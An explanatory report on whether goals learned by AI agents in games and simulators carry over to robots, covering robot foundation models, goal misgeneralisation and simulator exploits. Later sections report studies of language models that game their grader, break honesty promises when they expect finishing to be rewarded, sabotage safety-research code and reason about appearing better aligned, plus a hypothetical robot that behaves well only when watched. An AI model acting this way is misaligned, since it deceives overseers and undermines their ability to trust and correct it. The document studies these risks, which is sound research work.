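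DreamZero, an NVIDIA model described by Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, predicts the next stretch of video and the robot's actions together. Ye and colleagues call this kind of model a world action model. Leaving out the robot's joint readings, which the model also receives, the calculation has two parts:

P(video, actions | past images, instruction) = P(video | past images, instruction) × P(actions | past images, predicted video)

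The first part predicts what success would look like. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from the predicted video. *D2E* used the same kind of model to infer players' key presses from existing YouTube videos. DreamZero does both in one 14-billion-parameter network that began as a video generator.

Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds. Afterwards the system replaces the predicted pictures with real ones from the camera, so errors in the video do not build up. The first version took 5.7 seconds to calculate each prediction, which was too slow for a moving robot. Simplifying the calculation and running it on two of NVIDIA's data-centre chips reduced this to 0.15 seconds.

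Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two vision-language-action models, NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They trained all three on the same roughly 500 hours of demonstrations from the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot unrelated to the Unitree humanoid, and tested them in new places with new objects. On ten tasks absent from these demonstrations, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the better of the other two averaged 16.3%.

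These progress scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks, and complete successes are much rarer. In similar tests on a single robot arm, DreamZero averaged 49% progress but completed the task in only 9 of 40 attempts. GR00T N1.6 succeeded five times and π0.5 three times, so the evidence that DreamZero completes more tasks is weaker than the progress scores suggest.

Most of DreamZero's failures occurred because the model generated video of the wrong motion and the robot carried it out. Better video generators should therefore make better robot policies, although DreamZero also had trouble with tasks that require sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. Its visual memory is only about six seconds long.

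### Where the abilities come from

Web text and images teach a model what things are called and what people usually do with them. Video teaches it how things move. Robot demonstrations connect this knowledge to the commands of a particular robot, and simulation provides practice that would be slow or dangerous on a physical one.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* rates some of these sources by how closely they resemble the final robot, how varied they are and how easily a company can collect more:

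| Source | Resemblance to the robot | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People operating the robot remotely | High | Low | Low |
| People using hand-held grippers that record their movements | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Video from cameras that people wear | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Ratings don't show how much each source contributes to the finished policy. To measure that, researchers have to change one source and keep the rest of the training as similar as possible. Ye and colleagues ran several such comparisons, again measuring average progress. Tasks and amounts of training differ between rows, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

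| Change to the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding data from other robots to a vision-language-action model | Near 0% | 27.4% |
| Starting from a video model instead of an image-and-text model of similar size | 0% | 50% |
| Using varied demonstrations instead of repetitive ones, with 500 hours of each | 33% | 50% |
| Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing the test tasks | 38.3% | 54.3% |
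| Adding 20 minutes of video of another robot doing the test tasks | 38.3% | 55.4% |

The first row suggests that web knowledge alone poorly prepares a robot to learn from varied demonstrations. Without earlier robot training, the vision-language-action models sometimes reached towards the right object but could not handle it accurately. DreamZero both began as a video model and kept predicting video during robot training, and either change could account for much of the gain in the second row.

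The results for added video are promising but less certain than they look. The improvement from human video is 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13 points if the two tests were independent. The videos also gave the model examples of the test tasks, although it still had to infer the robot's movements because the videos contained no robot commands.

Companies are now using far more human video than this. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that it had pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video, about 170 years of waking life. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published research on how models become able to transfer from human video to robot tasks as they get larger. *ZimaBlue* (2026) is more selective, excluding low-quality web video from its first training stage. That stage mixes human, simulated and robot video of objects being handled,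 and leaves the action inputs blank.

Data from other robots helps most when a robot has little of its own. The Gemini Robotics Team trained its model on data from one robot at a time and then from three together. The humanoid, which had the least data, gained most from the other robots' data. A pair of robot arms with a large dataset gained little until the researchers changed the training method to bring out what the robots' movements had in common.

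Simulation's contribution to the largest models is harder to judge. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* reports that Skild AI trains across thousands of simulated humanoids, robot dogs and arms at once and can gather a thousand years of experience within days. This variety prevents the model from memorising what works for one body. However, Skild AI's account of its S1 model does not compare it with a version trained without simulation, so it does not show how much simulation helps.

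There is even less evidence about games. *D2E* and the similar experiments compared small models trained with and without gameplay, with mixed results. The Gemini Robotics Team lists robot data and public text, images and video as its sources. Some of that video may show people playing games, but its share of the very large collection is unknown.

### One video instead of hundreds of demonstrations

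S1, the Skild AI model that also learned soccer, takes its task from a video instead of a written instruction. Someone records the task once, and S1 carries it out with its own arms in the scene in front of it, without any change to its weights. Language models do something similar when a user puts an example in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

In one trial, Skild AI's staff filmed a person potting a plant, and the robot began the task on its own 11 minutes after they started recording. S1 had never trained on this task. It has also made pancakes and pour-over coffee, in runs of up to ten minutes.

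To measure the benefit, Skild AI trained two versions of the model on the same data, one given videos and the other written instructions. With 1,000 hours of training data, the written version did better on familiar tasks, by 53% to 43%. The video version overtook it as the data grew, and with 100,000 hours it succeeded at 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for the written version.

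These are success rates for single steps, and a person put things right after each failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. Without that help, a task of ten steps would succeed only

0.66¹⁰ ≈ 1.6%

of the time, if every step were equally hard and one failure ended the task. S1 often tries again after a mistake, so its real rate may be higher. The company's videos show it completing tasks with dozens of steps, but viewers can't tell how many attempts each one took.

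The comparison also reflects the value of a video prompt as much as the quality of the model. A video of someone flipping a pancake contains much more information than the words "flip the pancake". Skild AI found that the version given written instructions needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task, plus further training, to match S1 with one video. With 2,000 demonstrations it reached 86%, well above S1. A factory that wants one task done reliably may still prefer to collect the demonstrations.

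### What a new body still costs

A model that has learned a task still has to adapt to the robot that will perform it. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) defines the embodiment gap as the distance between what robots can share and what a particular robot can execute. A policy faces this gap when it moves from a real G1 humanoid to a robot with different arms. This differs from the reality gap, which a policy faces when it moves from a simulated G1 to a real one. An agent moved from a commercial game to a robot would face both.

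Domae and colleagues describe four kinds of work that remain on a new robot. Engineers may have to connect the model's plans to skills the robot already has. They have to calibrate its cameras and match the model's commands to its controls, since the same number may produce a faster movement on one arm than on another. They also have to get contact and force right, since the same command to move the hand slightly forward might make one gripper touch a cup and another knock it over. Finally, they have to make sure the robot can stop safely and recover when something goes wrong.

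Adapting a model to a new robot body now takes far less data, at least for robots with two arms. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, typically adapts to a new two-armed body with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that, as data per task increased, the model's success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on one new robot, the Dexmate, and from 6.7% to 53.3% on the small SO101 arms. The previous version reached only 33.3% on the Dexmate and 6.7% on the SO101.

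Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to a second robot with even less data, using 55 recordings that totaled about 30 minutes. It could still follow instructions involving objects that were not in the new recordings. However, both robots had two arms with similar grippers, and Ye and colleagues did not report a success rate for this test. They expect robots with more joints to need more data, because the model has to learn which of many possible commands would produce the motion in the video it generates.

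Foundation models sometimes let a robot perform a task without any examples from that robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model enabled a new robot to fold laundry, although it had no folding data for that robot. Gemini Robotics 1.5 likewise performed tasks on one robot that it had learned only from another's data. Both models had trained on many robot demonstrations, so these results show transfer between robots and provide little evidence about transfer from games.

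Customers still have to adapt a foundation model to their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which companies upload data from their robots, fine-tune a model on it and then run that model over the internet. The main benefit of starting from a foundation model is that customers need less data. Skild AI cites research in which policies trained from scratch matched a fine-tuned foundation model once they had enough demonstrations of the task. The cooking game's data likewise helped less as the amount of robot data increased.

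Safety is the least studied part of the embodiment gap. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 groups of methods by where the main remaining work lay, and none fell under safe stopping and recovery. They also checked what nine groups had published about moving to new robots, and for seven they could not determine how often people had intervened or how the robot had recovered from failure. A high reported success rate may therefore depend heavily on human intervention.

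### One model for games, conversation and robots

Pixels2Play, an agent for shooter games, has the wrong inputs and outputs for a robot. Foundation models are much less restricted because they can process images and text from almost any source, and ordinary software can translate their output into key presses or robot commands. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used one set of weights to play Atari games, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. General Intuition's model has since steered a robot around an office while playing a game on a nearby screen.

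*Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026) says that Google's latest robot planner takes text, images, video and audio as input, outputs text, and can operate a computer and call functions in other programs. With the same weights, it could therefore answer a question, click through a website and send a robot to fetch a cup. In principle it could also play a slow game, since a game is another computer program.

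This makes the threat models more plausible in one respect. A planner doesn't need to learn how to walk or grasp, because a separate action model supplies those skills. A planner that learned to search a building or get around a locked door in a virtual world might apply the same strategy by directing where a robot goes. Planning is then the skill that has to transfer, and it depends much less on the game's physics.

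Models that share a name can have different weights. SIMA 2 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 both come from Gemini, but their developers trained them further for different jobs, so practising in the game ASKA changed only SIMA 2. That practice would affect a robot only if Google DeepMind used the same model to control the robot, or added the game training to a model from which it later built a robot version. The model that controls a robot's movements may also be unable to converse. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for example, outputs only numbers for the robot's movements.

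Commercial robots also mostly take their tasks from instructions and their movements from demonstrations, so a game's score has little influence on what they do. Physical Intelligence's customers supply recordings of the work they want done. NVIDIA describes a robot that runs Skild AI's software and, in a project with the manufacturer Foxconn, installs parts and fastens 16 screws in a computer system. Skild AI does use reinforcement learning in simulation to strengthen its models, but a reward for fastening screws doesn't train a policy to seek kills or territory.

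Ye and colleagues noticed that the pretrained vision-language-action models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, probably because so many of their training demonstrations involved picking things up. This looks like a habit, since the robots kept grasping even when this did not help complete the task.

S1 can be much more flexible. After being shown a video of someone watering a plant with a watering can, it had only a cup of water in front of it and used that instead. A goal in the strong sense requires the ability to find new means to the same end. It also requires that the aim persist without a request, but S1's aim came from the video, which the operator could replace with another.

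## Do goals learned in games carry over?

Several of the threat models depend on a goal that training has built into a policy's weights, which would be much harder to replace than one that Skild AI's S1 takes from a video. Game agents sometimes learn a goal their trainers did not intend and pursue it skilfully in levels they have never seen. But the goals researchers have identified, such as moving towards the right of the screen, mean little outside the game. The evidence for a broader goal comes from large language models, some of which have learned to do what they believe their grader rewards.

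### Telling one aim from another

Researchers can test which goal an agent has learned by putting it where two candidate goals call for different actions. If every training maze had a lamp above the exit, for example, they could move the lamp to a dead end and see whether the agent heads for the lamp or the exit. The agent must still be able to navigate the maze, because if it gets stuck in the first corridor, researchers can't tell where it was going.

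Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They wanted to separate goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy skilfully pursues the wrong thing, from plain incompetence. They therefore compared two explanations for the path a policy takes. Either it is an "agent" that picks actions to reach some goal, or it is a "device" that follows fixed responses whatever the outcome:

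P(path | agent) = sum over possible goals of P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P(path | device) = sum over possible response rules of P(path | rule) × P(rule)

The calculation was tested in a small grid world where any open square could be the goal. For a policy that walked to the square where the goal had been during training, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy was an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck after starting somewhere else, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so researchers studying actual games have to rely on well-chosen tests.

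*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition. A policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as doing that task well, even if the policy doesn't represent the goal internally or "desire" it. Under either definition, a policy can have a goal without being able to find new means when its usual ones fail. Experiments that meet these definitions are therefore not enough to support a threat model in which a robot works around people's attempts to stop it.

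### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which software generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere they could reach.

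The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had always required the same actions, and the agents had learned to go right.

The agents did pick up the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, but not necessarily because the coin attracted them. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels, a small advantage of this kind could plausibly come simply from being good at avoiding monsters and lava.

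The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through to the other side.

The value network, which predicts future reward during training, gave its highest predictions when the agent was touching the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its predictions across 950 images. The two networks were trained together on the same reward but learned different proxies for it, and neither proxy was the coin. Inferring the agent's goal from its reward function would therefore have given the wrong answer for both networks.

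Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and doing so in more levels helped further. An agent that ran past the coin in those levels earned nothing, so the two aims no longer earned the same reward. The agent in *CoinRun* learned the intended goal with even less help. It continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved, but received no reward information there.

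Varying the goal's position in two per cent of training levels will not always be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then varied its position within a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on the corner to find the cheese until the region was quite large, even though it had become an unreliable guide long before.

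### Why the skill survives when the aim goes wrong

Training corrects a lack of skill in every CoinRun level, because an agent that falls into the lava never gets the coin. It corrects a wrong goal only in levels where that goal leads somewhere other than the coin. The original training had no such levels, so it gave the agents no reason to pursue the coin in particular. Langosco and colleagues add that a stand-in goal is often easier to learn than the real one, because it is easier to see or gives more frequent feedback.

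Ngo and colleagues also illustrate the difference between skills and goals with a hypothetical policy that has one part to predict outcomes and another to rank them. Better predictions make the policy more capable, but if the ranking is wrong, they also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong outcome. By the same reasoning, a more accurate simulator could help a robot's movements transfer to the physical world without improving its goals.

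Shah and colleagues describe a failure that nobody had deliberately set up. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order and continue alone.

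The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, repeatedly losing points, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could observe its own reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

This result counts against a common assumption, also behind the story of the drone that attacked its operator, that an agent trained on points will do whatever earns more of them. The agent kept following the bot even though its points were visible and falling.

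The same agent's skill was also easy to break. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. A robot's camera view differs from a game screen in many more ways. A goal can cause harm only if the agent still has the skills to pursue it, so a game agent placed in a robot would probably become incompetent long before anyone could find out what goal it had learned.

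| Rewarded for | Change in the test | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a coin at the end of the level | Coin moved | The right-hand end |
| Reaching cheese in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese moved | The corner |
| Reaching a yellow line | Choice between a yellow gem and a red line | The gem, 89% of the time |
| Opening chests, with keys scarce | Keys plentiful | The keys |
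| Visiting spheres in the right order | Partner bot follows a wrong order | The partner bot |
| Collecting apples while avoiding monsters, in short games | Longer games, with the monsters gone | Shields, more than was useful |

The last case comes closest to the fear that an agent will keep fighting when there is nothing left to fight. Shields protected the agent from monsters but earned no reward. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not, because its training had included time without monsters.

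Shah and colleagues caution that they built many of their examples to show the effect. The table therefore shows that the effect can happen in several kinds of game, but gives little evidence of how often it happens when no one sets out to produce it.

### How narrow are these aims, and how long do they last?

The agent that collected keys sometimes spent the rest of a level trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen. It seems to have learned to pursue the picture of a key without understanding what keys are for. It is hard to see what that goal would become in a robot. A robot that always turned right would drive in circles, so the goal "go right" doesn't carry over well either.

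Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this more systematically. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Some agents then had a second round of training with a different object. Brown and Young then gave each of the 108 agents a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The objects included one colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training.

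Nothing in the training required the agents to behave consistently when faced with these choices, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using a standard formula:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores 2 points more than object B, for example, the agent should choose A about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So these agents had something like an order of preference, even over objects that were new to them.

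The preferences followed visible features. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a cross mattered most. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their maze, where the agent preferred a gem of the right colour to a line of the right shape. Which feature an agent learns to pursue appears to depend on details of the images and training that a designer could easily overlook.

Brown and Young also found that agents that had learned to value a feature in the first round still valued it after the second, even when the second object lacked it. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and were slower to value the new one. Reversing the order of the rounds could considerably change the final preferences.

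Of these experiments, this one most directly supports the idea that a goal learned in a game could survive later training on a robot. The support is limited because both rounds of training used the same kind of maze, the same four movements and the same view. Fine-tuning on a robot changes all of these, and may overwrite the early preferences or put the robot in situations where they don't apply.

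In the same study, Brown and Young built a simple model that estimates an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked well even for types of training it had not been fitted to. Cotra wanted this kind of evidence that people can predict which goal a training procedure will produce. However, Cotra wanted it from many domains, and this study used only coloured mazes.

### Tricks that exploit the simulator

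An agent can also learn unintended ways to earn its reward, some of which depend on errors in the simulated physics. In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers earned it when they could see a hider. Hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and seekers learned to climb in using the ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could use them.

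The seekers responded by climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. Some hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to remove the ramps from the play area.

Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In digital evolution, programs or simulated bodies compete on a test, and the best ones reproduce with small changes. Some simulated creatures twitched small body parts so rapidly that calculation errors built up and carried them along at impossible speeds. Others, bred to move fast, grew very tall and fell over. A program meant to brake landing aircraft got a perfect score by applying a force that would have broken a real aircraft apart, but was so large that it overflowed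 the computer's number format and registered as zero.

Twitching and box surfing would fail on a physical robot because they rely on errors in the simulated physics. Twitching would not produce the extra energy, and a robot standing on a box cannot move the box by pushing on itself. Falling over would still work, since a tall robot picks up speed as it topples. That trick exploits a badly chosen score rather than a physics error.

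A trick that fools a sensor may also carry over to a physical robot. The simulated claw that moved between the camera and the ball exploited lines of sight, which simulators reproduce accurately, so a real claw in the same position would hide a real ball. The robot would do this out of habit rather than to earn a reward, but it could still mislead an operator who relied on the camera.

In at least one physical experiment, a search process satisfied a sensor without producing the intended behavior. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex reported an attempt to evolve electronic circuits that would produce a regular oscillation, testing the candidates as real circuits on a laboratory bench. Some scored well without oscillating on their own, because they had become radio receivers and were amplifying signals from nearby computers. The experiment used no simulator, so it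 is not a case of transfer, but it shows that real equipment has loopholes too, including some that a simulator's designers might not think to model.

Researchers are starting to train robots with graders that could contain such loopholes. Sharma and colleagues trained a robot arm using a vision-language model's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded. A policy trained this way might learn to make a drawer look closed without closing it. A more accurate physics simulation would not remove this loophole, because it would lie in the model's judgment.

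Language models also find loopholes of this kind. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate flaw, such as letting a model tamper with its reward or evaluate its own work. Models trained in these games often learned to exploit the flaw without being told to.

### Language models that follow the grader

A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards can apply that habit to almost any task, whereas a trick that works in one game is of little use in another. Researchers call this habit reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

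Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. Their team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took a language model and made two copies. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The documents for the other copy reversed the preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used a given style:

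gap = rate when the grader prefers the style and users do not − rate when users prefer it and the grader does not

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate that behaviour. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might have recognised the test and answered accordingly. They also checked the method on models deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please every time.

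They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke it.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
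|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest, so its honesty seems to have depended on who was scoring it and for what.

In 14 other coding tests, the checkpoints also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

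Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their definition leaves open whether a model treats reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The effect also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication does not show which feature of o3's training was responsible for the effect.

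Learning to cheat can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts when asked to work on a safety research project. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear better behaved than it was.

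Ordinary safety training fixed the model's behaviour in conversation but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of the spread of bad behaviour, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy because it can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

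These experiments are much stronger evidence than CoinRun that something like an aim can carry over from one task to another. But the models only wrote code and text, and none of them controlled a body. The misbehaviour also spread between tasks that a language model can already do.

### Why varied training could make this worse

Varied training helped the CoinRun agent learn the right aim, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. The reason has to do with how any trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning.

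*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every possible response by some factor, and these factors average 1. Then

change in how common a trait is = covariance of (having the trait, the response's factor)

If 10% of a model's responses mention the grader, and an update makes those responses 1.5 times as likely, the share rises to 15%. A trait can spread this way without causing higher reward, as long as it occurs more often in responses that receive higher reward. In a small simulated example, traits became more common if they were correlated with reward and less common if they were negatively correlated with it, as the formula predicts. A trait that no response displayed could not spread.

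Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, if a developer spends 1,000 updates on one game, a trick that works only in that game can be reinforced in all 1,000. If the developer spreads the updates evenly over 100 games, each such trick can be reinforced in only 10, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced in all 1,000.

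The toy model in *Physics of RL* behaves in the same way. Even when reward-seeking reasoning was very rare at the start, enough variety could make it dominate by the end. The boundary was close to a straight line when both quantities were plotted on logarithmic scales, which implies a relationship of the form

variety needed ≈ c × (starting probability)^−k

where c and k are positive constants. Making reward-seeking rarer at the start would therefore delay the problem without removing it.

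More variety fixed the CoinRun agent's behavior because some of the new levels penalized running to the right. It would not fix a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards, because no level would penalize it. Højmark and colleagues make this point about standard alignment training, which may only teach such a model more about what its graders like. How much this matters in practice is uncertain, because the argument about variety rests mainly on theory and toy models, and nobody has yet shown that adding more games to a real model's training makes it a reward-seeker.

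### Would a robot inherit an aim from a game?

The two bodies of evidence suggest that the answer depends on the system. A policy trained only on games learns goals defined by what it can detect there, such as a corner, a colour or another player. Nothing in a kitchen corresponds to the right-hand end of a level. If the policy's weights were put in a robot, its goal would have nothing to apply to, and its skills would probably have failed already.

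A broadly trained model could acquire a goal that still applies in a kitchen, such as "Do what the grader rewards." This goal applies in any situation the model treats as graded, including when a camera or a supervisor watches a robot. The model would need enough understanding to represent the grader, which an agent like the CoinRun player lacks. Its developers would also have to use the same weights for the robot, or build the robot's model from them.

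Reward-seeking would not make such a robot violent by default. A model that was rewarded for kills in a shooting game, and learned to please its grader as a result, would have no reason to shoot anyone if it believed the grader disapproved. The concern is closer to Cotra's, that the model might behave well only while it expects someone to check. For example, a robot that fetches medicine might handle the bottles carefully in view of the camera and carelessly elsewhere.

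None of these experiments tested whether violent content in games affects what a robot chooses to do. The projects that trained robot models on gameplay measured how often the robot completed its task. They did not compare robots trained on violent games with robots trained on peaceful ones.

To test whether goals learned in games carry over to robots, researchers could train one copy of a model on shooters and another on games about building or farming, for the same number of hours. After giving both copies identical robot training, they could present the robots with choices that their instructions leave open, such as whether to wait for a person to move or push past. If one robot pushed past in 5% of trials and the other in 10%, the researchers would need about 430 trials with each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to train several models of each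 kind, because two models trained on the same games can differ by chance.

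## Does behaviour in simulation predict behaviour on hardware, including harmful behaviour?

Comparing how often two robots push past people would take hundreds of trials with each, and real trials are slow and could hurt someone. Simulation would avoid both problems, provided its results held on hardware. For ordinary tasks, recent simulators predict fairly well which of several policies will do best on a real robot, but their estimates of how often each policy succeeds can be badly wrong. There is less evidence about harmful behaviour, but so far it suggests that tests with a simulated robot can show whether a language model will refuse a dangerous instruction, and that written questions to the same model are a poor guide.

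### Scenes rebuilt from video

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a phone video of a table into a working simulation. AI models pick out each object, build a 3D shape for it and estimate its weight and friction. A physics program then lets the objects settle so that none overlap. The process takes about five minutes per object, and for the robot experiments a person spent a few more minutes correcting the result.

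The researchers tested whether policies that do well in the rebuilt scene also do well at the real table. Five robot models, including DreamZero and π0.5, tried four easier tasks. Three of them also tried three harder tasks, after fine-tuning on 50 real demonstrations of each. Every policy had 25 attempts per task.

To measure agreement, they used the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

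Here xᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, yᵢ is its simulated success rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. If the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, r is 1. The average r over the seven tasks was 0.911.

They also measured how much the simulator's ranking mistakes mattered. For each policy, they found the largest difference in real-world success rate between it and any policy that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These differences averaged less than 2 percentage points, so a developer who used the simulator to choose among these policies would rarely have given up much real-world success.

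The success rates themselves often disagreed:

| Task | Policy | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | π0.5 | 92% | 88% |
| Put fruit on a plate | π0.5 | 72% | 80% |
| Clear a table | GR00T N1.7 | 8% | 28% |
| Stack a plate, bowl and cup | π0 | 100% | 34% |
| Store a marker in a drawer | π0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Throw a cup in a lidded bin | π0.5 | 48% | 4% |

On the four easier tasks, the real and simulated success rates differed by about 9 percentage points on average. On the three harder tasks they differed by about 36, and the simulated rate was never higher than the real rate. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap, because it would stay the same if a simulator halved every success rate. It can also depend on very little data. In the bin task, the three policies succeeded in 0, 1 and 0 of their 25 simulated attempts, so the correlation of 0.910 for that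 task comes from a single success.

The policies in the main comparison had learned from real robots. Agents that learn in a simulator are a harder case, and Ranawaka and colleagues' other results show why. They fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated demonstrations, real ones or both, and tested each version in both settings:

| Demonstrations | Drawer, simulation | Drawer, robot | Bin, simulation | Bin, robot |
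|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 60% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| Real | 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
| Both | 60% | 92% | 60% | 96% |

Policies did best in the setting their training demonstrations came from. On both tasks, the simulation-trained policy therefore outperformed the real-trained one in simulation but did worse on the robot. In the most extreme case, a policy trained from scratch for a two-armed robot completed the bin task in 97% of simulated attempts but in none on the physical robot. An agent trained in simulation may look far more capable there than it would be anywhere else.

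Training on varied scenes reduced this problem. SimFoundry can generate digital cousins, which are versions of a scene with different objects, layouts or tasks. Ranawaka and colleagues report average gains of 17 percentage points from varied objects, 21 from varied layouts and 40 from varied tasks. They present all three as real-world gains, but their detailed results for layouts and tasks come from simulated tests. On physical robots, training with varied objects raised success rates by 0 to 50 points. The largest gain was in putting unfamiliar pots on a stove, where success rose from 14% to 64%.

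### A simulator learned from video

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rebuilding by using a world model trained on recordings of real robot arms. Each test starts from real camera images, and the policy then acts inside the world model for 30 seconds. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, scores the resulting video from 0 to 5.

Across eight policies and 4,186 generated videos, these scores had a correlation of 0.989 with those on RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on tests of the same policies on physical robots. The evaluation took about 100 hours of computing on one data-centre chip.

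That figure is higher than SimFoundry's, but it comes from an easier test. RoboWorld gives each policy one overall score, averaged over hundreds of attempts at many tasks, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out. SimFoundry's correlation compares policies within each task. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, their correlation fell to 0.901.

For safety, how the world model fails matters more than the correlation. Its scenes are usually stable until the robot touches something, and then the object may fall apart or change shape. The judge has instructions to give partial credit when this happens, so that a policy doesn't lose points for the simulator's mistake. That is fair for ranking policies, but a safety test scored this way would be least reliable at the moment of contact, when a robot arm is most likely to hurt someone.

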